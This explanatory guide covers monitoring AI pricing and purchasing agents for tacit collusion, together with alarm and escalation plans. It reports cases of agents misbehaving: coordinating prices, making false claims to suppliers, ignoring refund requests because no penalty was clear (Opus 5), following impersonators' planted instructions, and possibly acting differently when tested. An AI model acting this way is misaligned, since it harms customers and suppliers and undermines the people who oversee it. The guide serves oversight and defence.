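Tacit collusion involves no messages between agents, and an agent's reasoning may mention only a wish to avoid a price war. Prices are therefore the main evidence. A firm sees its own costs and its rivals' public prices, but not its rivals' costs, sales or instructions to their agents. It can't tell whether a rival charges $44 because its supplier is more expensive or because its agent competes less aggressively.

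Rivals could run better screens if they pooled their figures, but exchanging confidential costs and sales would create the risk they wanted to detect. A marketplace or a competition authority is better placed to combine the data. Lee and Park warn that even then, a test on the whole market may show that prices are too high without showing which agent caused it.

A firm can still test its own agent by presenting it with price moves that a rival hasn't made, as Lee and Park suggest. Full logs make this easy. The bottle shop could take a week in which both shops charged $55, change the rival's price to $43.75 in a copy of the model's input, and see how the agent responds. The most profitable response for that week is about $41. If the agent stays at $55, it may have stopped looking for a better price, while a drop to $35 may be punishment for the rival's cut. A real shop would have to estimate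 the most profitable response from its sales, and an agent that recognises the test may respond differently.

According to an article abstract carried by PYMNTS, agents bargaining privately, for example over the last seat on a plane, could reach cartel-like outcomes through exchanges that nobody records. The abstract contrasts this with collusion over posted prices, which leaves a public signal that authorities can audit. If both firms keep logs of the bargaining, an investigator can combine them, but if either doesn't, customers may have no way to show what happened.

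### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority and the time to act on it. A plan for the failures in earlier sections might look like this:

| Alarm | Who hears first | What stops at once | Who can reverse it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival writes about prices, or the agent does | Competition lawyer | All the agent's messages to rivals | The lawyer decides on a written objection |
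| Margins rise with no cost to explain them | Pricing manager | Further price increases | The manager restores an earlier price |
| The agent makes a false claim to a supplier | Head of purchasing | Talks with that supplier | A buyer corrects the claim in writing |
| The agent ignores or refuses valid refunds | Customer service manager | The agent's power to refuse | The manager pays what customers are owed |
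| The agent leaks a limit or follows planted text | Head of purchasing and IT security | Orders and payments to that supplier | A buyer cancels what the contract allows |

A narrow pause is usually better than switching everything off, because people will hesitate to press a button that stops all sales. But freezing the agent's price can preserve the harm. If the agent's price has drifted from $40 to $55, the manager should go back to the last price a person approved, adjusted for costs. The manager should not call the rival to sort it out, because discussing prices could turn tacit collusion into an agreement.

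Deals are harder to reverse than prices, because the firm may already owe money. The agent shouldn't cancel a deal itself. The programmer Willison (2026) criticises an Andon Labs café experiment in which the agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders. He argues that people should review outgoing actions that affect others. A single call from a buyer at the firm would take less of the supplier's time than several emails.

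The firm also has to verify who is giving an agent instructions. At first, Andon Labs' agents could see only Slack users' display names. Some people copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve the final purchase. Only people with verified accounts should therefore be able to approve, pause or restart an agent.

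Slow responses from staff also cause problems. When Andon Labs' staff didn't answer refund requests for a while, the agent acting as chief executive began writing about a "nuclear payment" crisis and filled its records with meaningless tasks. The plan needs a deputy who takes over after a fixed time, and a standard reply that tells customers when a person will deal with their request.

After the immediate response, the firm should look for the cause, which may be its own instructions. One alert led OpenAI to rewrite a prompt whose wording had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop, so the firm should keep the alarm running after a fix.

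Staff, suppliers and customers need a way to report problems the alarms miss, and someone has to act on their reports. In the vending games, reports sent to the management inbox led to no action. In one July run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A reporting channel that never leads to action can do harm, since managers may believe it protects people while the agent's incentives stay the same. The channel needs a named person with a deadline and the power to change the outcome. A firm can test this by submitting an invented complaint every month and timing how long it takes for something to change.
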